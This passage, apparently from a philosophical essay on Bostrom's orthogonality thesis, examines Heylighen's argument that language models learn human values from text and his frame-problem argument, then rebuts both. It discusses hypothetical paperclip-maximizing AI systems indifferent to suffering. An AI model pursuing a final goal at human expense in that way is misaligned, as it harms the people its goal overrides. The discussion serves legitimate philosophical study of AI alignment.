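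The conceptual gap does help Bostrom here. If facts and definitions together entailed moral truths, a machine that rejected those truths would contradict itself, and better reasoning would correct it. Given the gap, it can be wrong about morality without contradicting itself. The bolder realists must say that intelligence also includes an ability to see moral truths that consistency doesn't require. Perhaps it does, and perhaps human beings have used this ability to overcome some of their evolved prejudices. But these realists would need to show that nothing could plan well without it. The comparison with calculus doesn't show this, because a machine that is indifferent to suffering may still build very good factories, whereas one that is bad at calculus will not.

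### Values learned from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing to predict how a text will continue. Since people usually write things their readers find acceptable, Heylighen thinks the models absorb human values along with human knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory, it will never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

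Heylighen adds a more general argument from the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant before acting. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, which gives around 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far less limited than chess, so an agent needs something that rules out most options before it considers them. In animals, evolution has provided feelings such as disgust at bitter berries, which may be poisonous. He concludes that a machine that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips could never cope with the real world, and that intelligence needs a large and varied set of values.

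The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs ways of telling what is relevant, but not that these have to be moral. A chess program has to ignore nearly all possible sequences of moves, and it does this with rules of thumb about strong positions that include no concern for its opponent. A paperclip machine could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about metals, markets and human behaviour, and keep each one only because it helps to make paperclips.

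Heylighen's claim about language models is more plausible, though his factory is a thought experiment and not a test. He says the texts they learn from are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, which is hard to believe, since those texts include crime novels and history books. As Dung notes, developers also train commercial models further by reinforcement learning, so what a model does depends on those rewards as well. Most importantly, Heylighen holds that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from the user's request. If so, their intelligence hasn't given them good final goals, and they fall outside Bostrom's thesis rather than refuting it.

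The models don't cross either the logical or the conceptual gap. A model writes that killing innocent people is wrong because it learned from many sentences in which people said that killing was wrong, not because it inferred this from a description of what happens when someone dies.
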